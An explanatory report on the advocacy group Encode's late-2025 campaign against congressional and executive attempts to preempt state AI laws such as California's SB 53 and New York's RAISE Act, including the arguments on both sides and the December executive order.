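# Encode's campaign against federal override of state AI laws, November and December 2025

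## Encode and the first attempt to block state AI laws

Encode is a US advocacy group that lobbies for laws on artificial intelligence (AI) in Washington and in state capitals. In November and December 2025 it campaigned against two attempts to stop states from regulating AI: a bid by Republicans in Congress to add a ban on state AI laws to the annual defence bill, and an executive order that President Trump signed on 11 December. Congress had already considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws between May and July 2025, but the Senate removed it from the federal budget bill by 99 votes to 1. Encode had fought that ban too, and it already had allies and arguments from that campaign.

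### The group and its people

Sneha Revanur founded Encode, then called Encode Justice, in July 2020, while she was in high school. At first she worried that courts and other public bodies would rely too much on biased or unreliable algorithms to make decisions. In May 2026 she told 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, that ChatGPT had changed her mind. She now fears that society underestimates what AI will be able to do.

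The group's methods changed as well. Encode began as a network of unpaid school and university students who could get a lot of people to call a member of Congress, but Revanur said in the same interview that it was hard to turn this into political results. Encode now employs lawyers and policy staff, and much of its work is bringing together organisations that already hold a view on some part of AI policy, such as child-safety groups, and letting them speak for themselves. It is still small, with ten people listed on its website.

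Revanur was Encode's president in late 2025 and still is. Adam Billen was vice president of public policy, Sunny Gandhi was vice president of political affairs, and Nathan Calvin was general counsel and vice president of state affairs. Billen and Gandhi have since become co-executive directors.

Encode says it is funded by individual donors and foundations, and it names seven funders. Two of them, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute, are known for backing work on catastrophic risks from AI. The others are America's Promise Alliance, the Archewell Foundation, the We Are Family Foundation, the Heising-Simons Foundation and the Responsible Technology Youth Power Fund. Encode says it refuses money from corporations, foreign governments and executives at top AI companies. Encode (2025) reported a modest $50,000 in federal lobbying expenses for April to June 2025,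 the quarter in which most of the budget-bill fight took place. That sum also covered its lobbying on defence policy and deepfake pornography.

### Preemption

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law on the same matter. For example, the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 stopped states from regulating airlines' "rates, routes, or services". States could no longer cap ticket prices, even though Congress was also cutting back federal control of fares. Many state laws affecting aviation survived, including rules on liability for damaged luggage and zoning around airports (Bullock, *AI Federalism*, 2025). How much state law is preempted depends largely on Congress's wording.

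It is normally Congress that has to choose them. The Constitution makes federal statutes supreme over conflicting state laws and gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. People who want federal preemption of AI laws start from the same place: Thierer, in testimony to the House Judiciary Committee, said that the Constitution gives Congress "the lead role in protecting interstate commerce" and urged it to use that role. A federal agency can displace state law too, but only by using a power that a statute gives it. A president's order directs the executive branch, and state legislatures are not part of the executive branch, so an order cannot cancel a state law by itself. (Hence "normally": a court can also strike down a state law that breaches the Constitution directly, for example by burdening trade between states too heavily, and no new statute is necessary for that.)

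In this debate, a moratorium is a fixed-term ban on states passing or enforcing AI laws. It is an unusually blunt form of preemption.

### What Encode stood to lose

Encode does much of its work through state law, and preemption could undo the results. The clearest case is California, where outside groups can formally sponsor a bill and help negotiate its text. In 2024 Encode co-sponsored SB 1047, State Senator Scott Wiener's bill to require audits and shutdown mechanisms for the most powerful AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and convened a group of experts instead. Wiener then wrote a narrower bill, SB 53, that drew on the experts' recommendations. The California Senate Rules Committee (2025) lists Encode as one of SB 53's three sponsors, with Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January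 2026.

SB 53 requires the largest developers of frontier models (the most capable AI systems) to publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report before releasing a new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. It also protects employees who report catastrophic risks and carries fines of up to $1 million per violation.

The negotiations over SB 53 brought Encode into conflict with OpenAI. Encode had filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company, and OpenAI responded with a subpoena. A sheriff's deputy served it on Calvin at home, during dinner, while the bill was at a critical stage. OpenAI called this routine litigation. Revanur told 80,000 Hours that she had worried about intimidation and about private conversations with legislators leaking. She said relations with the company have improved a good deal since.

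New York's RAISE Act, which Encode supported, similarly requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*.

The RAISE Act, one of Encode's two main state bills, was especially exposed because it remained unsigned throughout the autumn campaign. The legislature passed it in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign it until 19 December, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). She signed it eight days after Trump signed his order, and on the condition that lawmakers would amend it. The amended version, which she signed in March 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and closely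 tracks California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

Revanur acknowledged to 80,000 Hours that many companies were already writing safety plans voluntarily, and she does not claim that either law is transformative. She values the laws because they build expertise in state governments, which could act quickly if Washington does not. They also give Encode bargaining power, because opponents of preemption can refuse any federal law weaker than what the states already have. A ban on state AI laws without a federal law to replace them would have removed both.

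### The ten-year ban in the budget bill

The House of Representatives passed such a ban on 22 May 2025, by 215 votes to 214, as part of the budget bill that became the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The ban would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate* notes that late changes to the text exempted state laws that carry criminal penalties. The bill also exempted "generally applicable" laws, meaning laws that apply to AI in the same way as to everything else.

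Bullock, who writes for the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, called the ban unprecedented because it combined very broad preemption with no federal rules to replace the state laws. Congress has sometimes deregulated and kept the states out, as it did with air fares in 1978, but only in a narrow area that it understood well. It has also sometimes preempted broadly, as with medical devices, where an elaborate federal system of regulation replaces state rules. To match the AI ban, the 1978 Act would have had to forbid nearly every state law about aeroplanes. Bullock thinks frontier AI development would ideally be mainly a federal matter, which gives his objection some weight.

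Opposition in the states was quick and came from both parties. On 3 June, 260 state legislators from all 50 states wrote to Congress that the ban would "cut short democratic discussion of AI policy in the states". Brandon Guffey, a Republican state representative from South Carolina, and Liz Larson, a Democratic state senator from South Dakota, led the letter. MacKenzie, in *State Lawmakers Urge Congress to Drop AI Law Preemption*, counted 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent among the signatories. In *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*, the Transparency Coalition, another advocacy group, named Encode, Common Sense, Americans for Responsible Innovation, Mothers Against Media Addiction and itself as organisers of the effort.

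Encode contributed a press statement in support that day. In it, Billen argued that Congress would be removing protection against harms people were already suffering, such as deepfake pornography and AI-driven fraud. He said that a few years earlier nobody had foreseen either problem, and that "without state action victims everywhere would still be vulnerable". The statement added that no federal safeguards would replace the state laws.

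Billen could have chosen stronger examples. The House text exempted criminal laws, so states that had criminalized deepfake pornography could have kept prosecuting it. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Encode had helped pass and Trump had signed in May, also provided a federal safeguard. Ordinary fraud statutes would probably have counted as generally applicable laws, which the ban would have left in place. The ban would have fallen hardest on civil rules written specifically for AI, such as limits on companion chatbots for children or the disclosure duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Billen's more general point, that legislatures need room to respond to harms nobody has predicted, holds up better because it does not depend on the two examples.

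Calvin made clear in June that Encode did not object to preemption itself. He told TechCrunch that if the federal government wanted to pass strong AI safety legislation and then preempt the states, he would "be the first to be very excited about that" (*Congress might block state AI laws for a decade*).

### The Senate version and the vote

The budget bill appealed to supporters of the ban because the Senate could pass it by simple majority, without Democratic votes, under a procedure called reconciliation. But the Byrd Rule restricts provisions in such a bill that are mainly about something other than the budget, and a flat prohibition on state laws looked vulnerable under it. So on 5 June Senate Republicans, led by Ted Cruz of Texas, chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, made the ban a condition of federal funding. Their version offered states an extra $500 million through the Broadband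 Equity, Access, and Deployment programme (BEAD), a federal fund of about $42 billion for internet access. A state that wanted a share of the new money would have had to observe the moratorium. A state that turned it down could, in principle, have carried on regulating.

The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, accepted this approach but later required explicit wording that the condition applied only to the new $500 million. Encode was still concerned, and on 28 June it published a letter to Congress that it had led with Common Sense Media, Fairplay and the Young People's Alliance, on behalf of more than 140 organisations. In the accompanying release, Encode (2025) argued that a state taking any of the new money would put its entire share of the existing $42.5 billion at risk, because the federal agency in charge could withdraw money it had already committed. The Center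 for American Progress (2025), a left-leaning think tank, had read an earlier revision in much the same way. Both opposed the ban, and no court settled the question because the ban never became law. But a state treasurer would have had to take the risk seriously, and a poor rural state might have been unable to refuse the money.

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, shared the 28 June letter publicly. She then made a deal with Cruz that cut the ban to five years and exempted some state laws, including some on child safety. But the exemption covered only laws that put no undue or disproportionate burden on AI systems. Encode and its allies objected that laws written to deal with AI burden it by design. Blackburn soon abandoned the deal, saying that until Congress passed its own protections "we can’t block states from making laws that protect their citizens".

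On 1 July, during a 27-hour session of votes on amendments, she joined Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, and other senators in proposing to strike the moratorium. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, reports that the amendment passed 99–1, with only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voting against it. Trump signed the budget bill on 4 July without the ban.

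The margin is weaker evidence of opposition to preemption than it seems. Only one senator voted against striking the provision, so Cruz must have voted to strike what he had spent a month rewriting. Most likely, the collapse of the deal with Blackburn had already settled the outcome, and few Republicans saw any point in going on record for a provision that was going to fail. In a comment published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, the group's president, Brad Carson, concluded that "freezing state AI laws without a serious replacement is a political nonstarter". That conclusion leaves open what would happen to a ban that came with a replacement.

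Encode had lobbied the Senate directly as well as through letters. Its *Lobbying Report* (2025) lists Gandhi and Billen as lobbyists on the preemption provisions. Encode also campaigned with two other advocacy organisations, Demand Progress and the Tech Oversight Project, to track senators' votes and mobilise their constituents. Encode now says that it built and still runs the coalition against preemption, though other groups also claim a large part in the victory.

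Supporters of the ban kept pushing for it after the vote. Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said, "We're still gonna work it". By November, Republican leaders were considering adding the ban to the defence bill.

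## The case for overriding state AI laws, and the two attempts to do it

Supporters of preemption argue that when a state regulates how companies build AI models, it is in practice regulating for every other state too, because a company usually builds one model and offers it across the whole country. David Sacks, a technology investor who advised Trump on AI and cryptocurrency, made a constitutional version of this argument in a post on X on 8 December 2025, which MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative campaign against online censorship, quotes at length. He wrote that a developer may design a model in one state, train it in another and run it in a third, and that this is "clearly interstate commerce", which the Constitution leaves to the federal government.

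### The argument for a single national rule

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, had already set out this argument in more detail. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025), a paper for the firm, proposed that Congress write the rules for the national AI market and that states punish harmful uses of AI within their borders, such as fraud and civil rights violations. *Who regulates AI*, from the firm's policy newsletter, makes the same distinction. It argues that a state can decide how its schools and hospitals use AI, but that a state that sets rules for building models is shaping the technology for the whole country.

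The firm's argument supports only part of the summer's ten-year ban, which would also have overridden many state rules on how people use AI. But it does support overriding SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because both regulate how companies develop and release models.

The legal basis is the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine that lets courts strike down state laws whose burden on interstate trade is "clearly excessive" compared with their local benefits. Some courts also use it to stop states from controlling conduct that takes place entirely elsewhere. The Supreme Court narrowed the doctrine in 2023, when it upheld a California law against selling pork from cruelly confined pigs. The Court stressed that farmers could raise all their pigs to California's standard, keep a separate herd for California, or stop selling there.

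Perault and Ramaswamy think many AI developers have no such choices. A small company might publish a model for anyone to download and modify. Under the RAISE Act as the legislature passed it, they argue, that company could be liable if somebody else used the model for a service in New York, even if the company had forbidden its use there, because users can easily get around such a ban. This is probably the paper's best point, but it may not win in court. *AIN Outlines Constitutional Guardrails to Protect Little Tech*, a legal memo from the start-up group American Innovators Network, concedes that states are in a fairly strong legal position when they regulate AI that companies develop, deploy or sell inside the state, even if the law also affects behaviour elsewhere. A statute from Congress would stop the states much more reliably than a series of lawsuits.

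Another argument for an override is the cost of complying with many different state laws. At the signing ceremony for the December order, Sacks counted more than 1,000 AI bills in state legislatures, with more than 100 already passed, and said a quarter were in California, New York and Illinois. TechNet, an association of technology executives, called the result "a maze of conflicting and unworkable requirements". Justin Hendrix, the editor of Tech Policy Press, describes the figure of 1,000 as disputed in *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation* (2025). By Sacks's own count, roughly nine in ten of the bills had not become law, and the count does not show how many of the rest conflict with each other.

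Even so, compliance costs fall more heavily on small companies. A large company can have its lawyers handle fifty sets of rules, while a start-up often has no general counsel. Perault and Ramaswamy cite a study of Europe's privacy law that found small companies' profits fell by 12% after it passed, compared with less than 5% for large ones. Their argument also has support from Jared Polis, Colorado's Democratic governor. He signed the state's 2024 law on "algorithmic discrimination", meaning AI systems that treat protected groups worse, then campaigned to have it substantially amended and backed a federal moratorium.

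The argument about small companies is much weaker against the two laws Encode was defending, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because they put their main duties on the largest developers. Neither law makes a company get the state's permission to release a model, so Trump's version of the argument doesn't fit them either. In a post on 8 December quoted by StateScoop, he wrote that a company can't be expected to get "50 Approvals every time they want to do something".

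Supporters also object that a few states end up governing the rest. In a fact sheet on the order, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the administration said the most restrictive states should not "dictate national AI policy". Sacks aimed this argument at conservatives such as Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida, who wanted to keep their own power to regulate. Republican states could pass laws against political bias in AI, he told them, but those laws would have limited effect while "Blue States like California have the most market power". He pointed to the Google image generator that had produced a black George Washington as the kind of thing that "ideological meddling" leads to. (No state law had made Google do that.)

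The complaint about California is stronger than the example suggests. New York's lawmakers later reduced the problem of conflicting rules by rewriting the RAISE Act to follow SB 53, which spread California's rules to New York.

The last argument concerns China. Cruz posted on 9 December that opponents of Trump's plan "would cede ground to China", according to Roll Call's *With executive order, Trump moves to undo state AI laws* (2025). Wichita Liberty's *Trump Signs Executive Order Centralizing AI Regulation Under Federal Control* quotes the fuller version he gave at the signing. Cruz said that President Clinton chose to regulate the internet lightly in the 1990s, and that the American economy, about the same size as Europe's in 1993, is now more than 50% larger. He added that whichever country wins the AI race will build its values into the technology, and that China's are surveillance and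 central control.

Cruz himself attributed America's lead to shale oil and gas as well as technology, so the comparison can't show how much light regulation contributed. A bigger gap in the argument is that fear of falling behind China is a reason for both states and the federal government to regulate lightly, since a demanding federal law would slow American companies down too. Calvin's offer in June, to accept preemption in return for a strong federal safety law, would have addressed the complaint about fifty rulebooks but not Cruz's worry about China. People who wanted "one federal standard" could therefore disagree about how strict it should be.

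### The defence bill

On 17 November Steve Scalise of Louisiana, the House majority leader, told the Washington news outlet Punchbowl News that Republican leaders were considering using the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) to pass preemption. "We're still looking at trying to do that," he said. He said of the summer attempt, "We obviously tried on preemption in the One Big Beautiful Bill. It got removed." The Tech Oversight Project's *Zombie AI Preemption Resurrects Despite Near-Universal Opposition* (2025), an alert to opponents, reproduces the interview.

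The NDAA is the annual defence policy bill. Congress treats it as a bill it must pass, which makes it attractive to anyone with a proposal that would struggle alone. Leaders of the two chambers negotiate a final text and members then vote on the whole package, so a senator who dislikes one provision has to decide whether to vote against the defence bill over it. In *Last-Minute AI Law Preemption May Sneak into the NDAA*, written for Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie pointed out that neither the House nor the Senate had put preemption in the version it passed. Scalise would have had to add it at the end, either during the negotiations or as a floor amendment.

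But a defence bill also gives opponents leverage over the leadership. The summer's budget bill needed only a simple majority in the Senate. Lima-Strong (2025) explained in *Congress Gears Up for Year-End Fight Over Moratorium on AI Laws* that the NDAA needs 60 votes in practice, and therefore the support of some Democrats. Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator from Hawaii, called the idea "a poison pill" on the day of Scalise's interview and promised to block it. Leaders don't want to lose votes on defence over an unrelated provision, and if enough members threaten to vote no, the easiest response is to remove it.

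Trump joined the push on 18 November, writing on Truth Social that the country needed "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes", and that without it China would catch up. He wrote that Congress could put the standard in the NDAA or pass it separately, according to MLex's *US President Trump calls for 'one Federal Standard' for AI regulation* (2025). He had made no direct public statement during the summer fight, though Cruz had referred to his support, according to IAPP's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam*. Republicans who had resisted Cruz in July would now have to oppose the president if they held their position.

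Sacks and Scalise led the effort behind the scenes and wanted above all to prevent regulation in New York and California, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg (*Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry*, Bloomberg Government, 2025). For Encode, the measures at stake were New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53.

Cruz and Scalise were showing language to other members, but nobody published a text, and on 2 December Adams (2025), writing for the conservative Daily Signal, still could not say what it contained. The public therefore did not know how long a ban would last, whether it would apply to every state or only to those taking federal money, which laws it would spare, or whether a federal standard would come with it. The question of a federal standard mattered for the vote count. Punchbowl reported that moderate Democrats and several conservative Republicans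 were open to a federal law that preempted the states, but would not accept a blanket pause before one existed. Trump promised a standard in his post, but Lima-Strong, writing the same day, saw no sign that Congress was close to producing one.

On 2 December, Scalise gave up on using the defence bill (NDAA) to override state AI laws. Everett (2025) had reported the day before, in *Fight over state-level AI rules heats up in Congress*, that Trump might issue an executive order if that attempt failed. A draft of such an order had been circulating since 19 November.

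### What the December order does

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 (the December order) on 11 December. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the official text in the Federal Register, sets a policy of sustaining American "global AI dominance" through a "minimally burdensome" national framework. It then directs several parts of the executive branch to act against state laws that don't fit that framework. These instructions work through courts, funding, federal agencies and, eventually, Congress, and none of them repeals a state law.

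**The AI Litigation Task Force.** The attorney general had 30 days, until 10 January 2026, to set up a unit whose only job is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the order's policy. It can argue that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, which is Andreessen Horowitz's argument, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is otherwise unlawful. *White House Circulates Draft Executive Order Targeting State AI Laws* (Hendrix, 2025) mentions that Shakeel Hashim of the newsletter Transformer noticed the resemblance to the firm's paper when the draft came out. A judge can block a state law if the Task Force shows that it conflicts with the Constitution or federal law, but a conflict with the president's policy is not enough. Companies have to keep obeying the state law during the case, which could take years, unless a judge suspends the law.

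**The Commerce Department's list.** Within 90 days, by 11 March, the secretary of commerce was to publish an evaluation identifying "onerous" state AI laws and those the Task Force should look at. The order does not define "onerous", but it requires the list to include laws that make AI models "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may force companies to disclose information in ways that violate the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution. The disclosure category should have worried Encode most, since SB 53 and the RAISE Act are largely disclosure laws. A listed law remains binding, but the listing exposes the state to the order's other measures, starting with the loss of federal money.

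**Broadband money.** Also within 90 days, the Commerce Department was to make states with "onerous" laws ineligible for part of BEAD, the broadband fund that Cruz had tried to use in June. A state could keep its law by giving up that money. The restriction covers only "non-deployment funds", the money states would have left over after the administration cut the cost of building their networks. It applies "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", so the statute that created BEAD still limits it.

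The order also directs every federal agency to assess whether it can attach similar conditions to its discretionary grants. A state that already has an offending law could get such a grant by signing a binding agreement not to enforce the law while the grant lasts. This comes closest to the moratorium that Congress had refused to pass, although each state would have to agree to it. The condition can apply to any law the Task Force has challenged, and as the order is worded, an agency would not have to wait for a court to rule on the challenge.

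**The FCC proceeding.** The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates telecoms and broadcasting. The FCC's chairman must open a proceeding within 90 days of the Commerce list on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. Opening a proceeding changes nothing for the states, and the FCC could decide against a standard. If it adopted one, and courts agreed that Congress had given it that power, the standard could directly displace the reporting duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act. It would also replace them with a federal rule, which the summer's ban would not have done.

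**The FTC statement.** The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a federal ban on deceptive business practices. The order gave the FTC's chairman 90 days to explain when that ban preempts state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs". The theory is that if a state makes a company's model give false answers, the company can't obey the state without deceiving its customers, so federal law must override the state law. In the order, Trump gives the example of Colorado's discrimination law, which he says "may even force AI models to produce false results". A policy statement explains how the FTC interprets its statute. Companies and the Task Force can cite it, but judges don't have to agree with it, and states can keep enforcing their laws in the meantime. The statement would be hard to use against SB 53, which doesn't require models to give particular answers.

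**A proposal for Congress.** Finally, Sacks and the president's science adviser were to recommend a federal law preempting state AI laws that conflict with the order's policy. The order sets no deadline. This is the only measure in the order that could lead to preemption on the scale Scalise and Cruz wanted, but it has no legal effect until Congress passes a law.

### What changed after the leak

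Transformer published the full draft of 19 November, and a LessWrong forum post, *Rumored Trump EO*, reproduces it. Most of the mechanisms are the same in both versions. The biggest changes are in how the White House justified the order and what it promised to leave alone.

In the draft order, the White House attacked SB 53, without naming it, as a "complex and burdensome" law based on the "purely speculative suspicion" that AI might pose catastrophic risks. It also blamed "sophisticated proponents of a fear-based regulatory capture strategy" for inciting such laws. Regulatory capture means that an interest group bends regulation to its own benefit. Encode, as a sponsor of SB 53, could reasonably have read this as an accusation against itself. The final order omits both passages, names only Colorado, and includes more about start-ups and about states regulating beyond their borders.

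This helped SB 53 less than it might seem, because the signed order kept the instruction to list suspect disclosure laws word for word and also kept the FCC proceeding. At the signing, Trump complained that companies had to go to "California, New York, and various other places" for approval.

The other edits were modest. The draft told the Task Force to challenge state AI laws in general. The final order limits it to laws inconsistent with the order's policy, but that policy is vague enough to cover a great many of them. The broadband condition now applies to "onerous" laws. The final order also lets the Commerce Department praise state laws that promote innovation.

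The draft order had exempted no state laws, and the exemptions added to the final version got more attention than any other change. Under the final order, the proposal for Congress must not preempt otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, on computing and data-centre infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), or on a state's own purchase and use of AI. Other topics can be added. The child safety exemption seemed to answer Republicans who had objected in July that a ban would leave children unprotected.

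The order's exemptions are only partial. They are in section 8(b), and by their wording they restrict "the legislative recommendation". The sections on the Task Force, the Commerce list, the grants, the FCC and the FTC contain no exemption for child safety or anything else. The Task Force could therefore sue over a state law on chatbots for children, and the Commerce Department could put that law on its list. Casey Mock, who teaches technology policy at Duke University, read the order the same way in *Tomorrow's Mess*, a blog post that the National Education Policy Center republished. Mock is a firm critic of the order and accused Sacks of misleading Republican governors about it, but the order's text supports his reading on this point.

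Sacks said at the signing that the administration would not push back on "kids safety". The secretary of commerce can keep that promise by leaving child safety laws off the list, and the attorney general can keep it by not suing over them, but the order doesn't require either of them to do so.

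## Encode's case, its campaign, and the end of the defence-bill attempt

Encode said very little in public about the defence-bill attempt. There is no known statement from Billen, Revanur, Calvin or Gandhi on it or on the draft executive order that leaked on 19 November. Only Billen is on record about the order Trump signed. Encode signed two letters led by other groups, one to Congress about the defence bill and one to Trump about the order. The summer campaign is the best source for Encode's reasons in its own words.

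### Encode's own argument

In May 2025 Encode, Common Sense Media, Fairplay and the Young People's Alliance led a letter from 77 groups against the ten-year ban. Common Sense Media (2025) published the letter with a statement from Billen, who said that "Big Tech knows it can stall legislation in Congress," so it now wanted to take away the states' power to protect people as well. Encode reused the quotation in June.

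Billen's argument is about bargaining power. A company that can block a bill in Congress still has to worry about what California or New York will do, which gives it a reason to accept a federal law. If Congress stops the states first, the company loses that reason. Sam Hiner, executive director of the Young People's Alliance, made this point explicitly in the same release, saying that a ban would give the industry "all the leverage to stop federal legislation".

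The companies' behaviour in the autumn gave the argument some support. Insurance Journal's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) reports that Meta, OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz had all argued for a federal standard that would override state laws. They would have had much less reason to want one if the states had done nothing. But the argument is only about the order in which Congress should act, and gives no reason to keep state laws once a good federal law exists. This fits Calvin's remark in June that he would welcome preemption in exchange for strong safety legislation.

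Encode took a harder line than Calvin's in the letters it signed. In July, soon after the Senate vote, it and four other groups led a letter urging congressional leaders not to revive the ban. The signatories welcomed federal protections, but not at the expense of states' authority to protect their own residents. Encode kept to this position in its autumn letters, probably because it needed wording that even the least flexible of its many partners would accept.

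### The letter of 19 November

Two days after Scalise said he was looking at the defence bill, about 255 organisations wrote to the leaders of both chambers and to the senior Republican and Democrat on each Armed Services Committee, who were negotiating the final text. Demand Progress' *250+ Orgs to Congress* (2025) names Demand Progress as the convener. The letter, Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA* (2025), lists "Encode AI" among the signatories.

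The list is wide-ranging but leans left. It includes large unions such as the Service Employees International Union and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, civil rights groups, Greenpeace USA, Mozilla and parents' groups concerned with online safety. It also includes OPERA America, several anti-nuclear campaigns, a German software company and a group trying to stop a data centre in Pine Island, Minnesota. Americans for Responsible Innovation, one of the most active opponents of preemption, is not on the list.

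In much of the letter, the signatories argued that Congress had failed to pass comprehensive protections, so removing the states' laws would leave many harms with no rules at all. They wrote that a company could deliberately design an algorithm to cause foreseeable harm and still be "unaccountable to lawmakers and the public". That overstates the effect of even the summer's ban, which spared criminal and generally applicable laws.

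They made a better version of the point in only one sentence of the letter. General laws against discrimination or negligence are hard to enforce if nobody can find out what an AI system did. Suppose a landlord's screening software rejects a tenant because of her race. She can sue under ordinary housing law, but first she has to learn that software made the decision and what it took into account. A state disclosure law could give her that information. If Congress overrode the disclosure law but kept the housing law, she could still sue but might never learn that she had grounds to.

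The signatories also argued that states were responding to documented harms. They cited chatbots that had sexual conversations with minors or encouraged them to hurt themselves, biased decisions about healthcare, and deepfake pornography. They wrote that two-thirds of the states had "considered" AI laws, which was out of date and understated their case. BusinessGhana's *The race to regulate AI sparks shutdown* counts 38 states that had adopted more than 100 AI laws in 2025 alone, mainly on deepfakes, disclosure and government use of AI. The old figure probably survived because the coalition reused its text, since the same sentence appears in a letter that the National Consumer Law Center (2025) published in May, during the fight over the budget bill.

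The signatories also argued that accountability makes people more willing to use a new technology. They compared AI to the car and the industrial revolution, and wrote that the public would benefit from AI only if people had "a reason to trust it". This is a reasonable answer to the claim that rules slow innovation, but it doesn't help much with the question of whether Congress should override state AI laws, because people could trust AI under federal rules just as well as under state ones. The same is true of the poll cited in the letter, in which 80% of Americans wanted to maintain rules for AI and data security.

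Finally, the signatories cited the Senate's 99–1 vote in July as proof that the country had rejected preemption. The vote gave Scalise good reason to expect political opposition, but it concerned one particular ban with no federal standard attached.

Nobody had published the provision, so the signatories were predicting its effects when they wrote that "this preemption language" would bar state attorneys general from enforcing their laws, and that protections for civil rights, children's privacy and chatbot transparency "would be invalidated". Their predictions were sensible, given what the House had passed in May. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* (2025) likewise suggested that a provision introduced so late might well resemble the summer's moratorium.

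*Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* (Belanger, 2025) stated as fact that the measure would block state AI laws for a decade, though no public text gave a period. A Bloomberg report in Insurance Journal said that some of the proposals circulating in Congress would have replaced state rules with a narrow set of federal standards. If negotiators had settled on one of those, the letter's central complaint, that nothing would replace the state laws, would have been technically wrong, though the signatories could still have complained that the federal standards were too weak.

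The letter does not mention SB 53 or the RAISE Act, the two main laws Encode was using it to defend. It addresses catastrophic risk in only part of one sentence, which mentions cyberattacks on infrastructure and biological weapons after rents and civil rights. Focusing on other issues made tactical sense, because far more members of Congress had heard from parents about chatbots than from anyone about frontier safety frameworks.

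### The other opponents

State lawmakers wrote to Congress on 24 November. MLex's *280 US state lawmakers say Congress shouldn't preempt their AI laws* (2025) and MacKenzie's *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA*, written for Americans for Responsible Innovation, give different totals, but MacKenzie's own breakdown (176 Democrats, 103 Republicans and one independent, from 43 states) adds up to 280. More legislators signed than in June, but they came from 43 states instead of all 50, and the number of Republicans fell from 130, half of the signatories, to 103, a little over a third. The most likely reason for the fall in Republican signatures is that Trump had come out for preemption six days earlier, so a Republican who signed was now opposing him as well as Cruz.

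State attorneys general followed on 25 November with a bipartisan letter asking Congress to "not inject an AI moratorium" into the defence bill. JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* reports that they warned about scams, chatbots behaving inappropriately with children, and "delusional" AI outputs that endanger users' mental health. The Regulatory Review's *President Trump Targets State AI Regulations* (2026) puts the number of attorneys general at 36. Their objection had a practical weight that an advocacy group's lacked, because they would have had to stop enforcing their own laws.

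*Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (Transparency International U.S., 2025), a letter of 2 December, made the case for SB 53 that the big coalition letter had left out. Ten organisations led by the National Whistleblower Center, joined by individuals including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, pointed out that SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic risks even when their company has broken no law. They also explained that ordinary whistleblower protection would not be enough, because most such laws protect people who report violations, and employees would have fewer violations to report safely if Congress removed the state AI laws. The signatories wanted a federal whistleblower law but refused in advance to accept one in exchange for preemption. Encode did not sign the letter, even though it had sponsored SB 53.

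Fewer Republicans opposed the provision, but their opposition mattered more to Scalise. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri called it "terrible" and wrote that it "should remain OUT". Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, also opposed it. Brandon Guffey, the South Carolina Republican who had helped lead the June letter, said he agreed about not overregulating, but that the federal government had no right to stop him from protecting his constituents. The states' rights argument let Republicans like him oppose the ban without having to defend California's laws.

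### How the bid ended

On 2 December Scalise told reporters that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption. "But we're still looking at other places, because there's still an interest," he added. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, had said earlier that day that both sides were "kind of dug in" and that the White House was working with members of both chambers on something "that works but preserves states' rights".

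Insurance Journal describes resistance from lawmakers on the defence committees in both chambers, who wanted to get a defence bill passed. Mike Rogers, the Alabama Republican who chaired the House committee, planned to release the compromise text two days later, which left very little time to negotiate. The released text did not include preemption. A news report reposted on the blog Spiegelstuff (2025) lists it among the technology provisions that fell short, "despite support from President Trump".

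### Who stopped it

Encode makes the largest claim about its role on its website, where a section on the ten-year moratorium says "We built and still run the historic coalition" against preemption in Congress. Its staff biographies are more modest. Encode's *Adam Billen* credits Billen with having "helped defeat a moratorium", and Encode's *Sunny Gandhi* uses the same verb for Gandhi's work on federal preemption. A biography published by World Without Exploitation, an anti-trafficking coalition, says Billen "twice" worked to defeat moratoriums, so it probably includes the defence-bill attempt.

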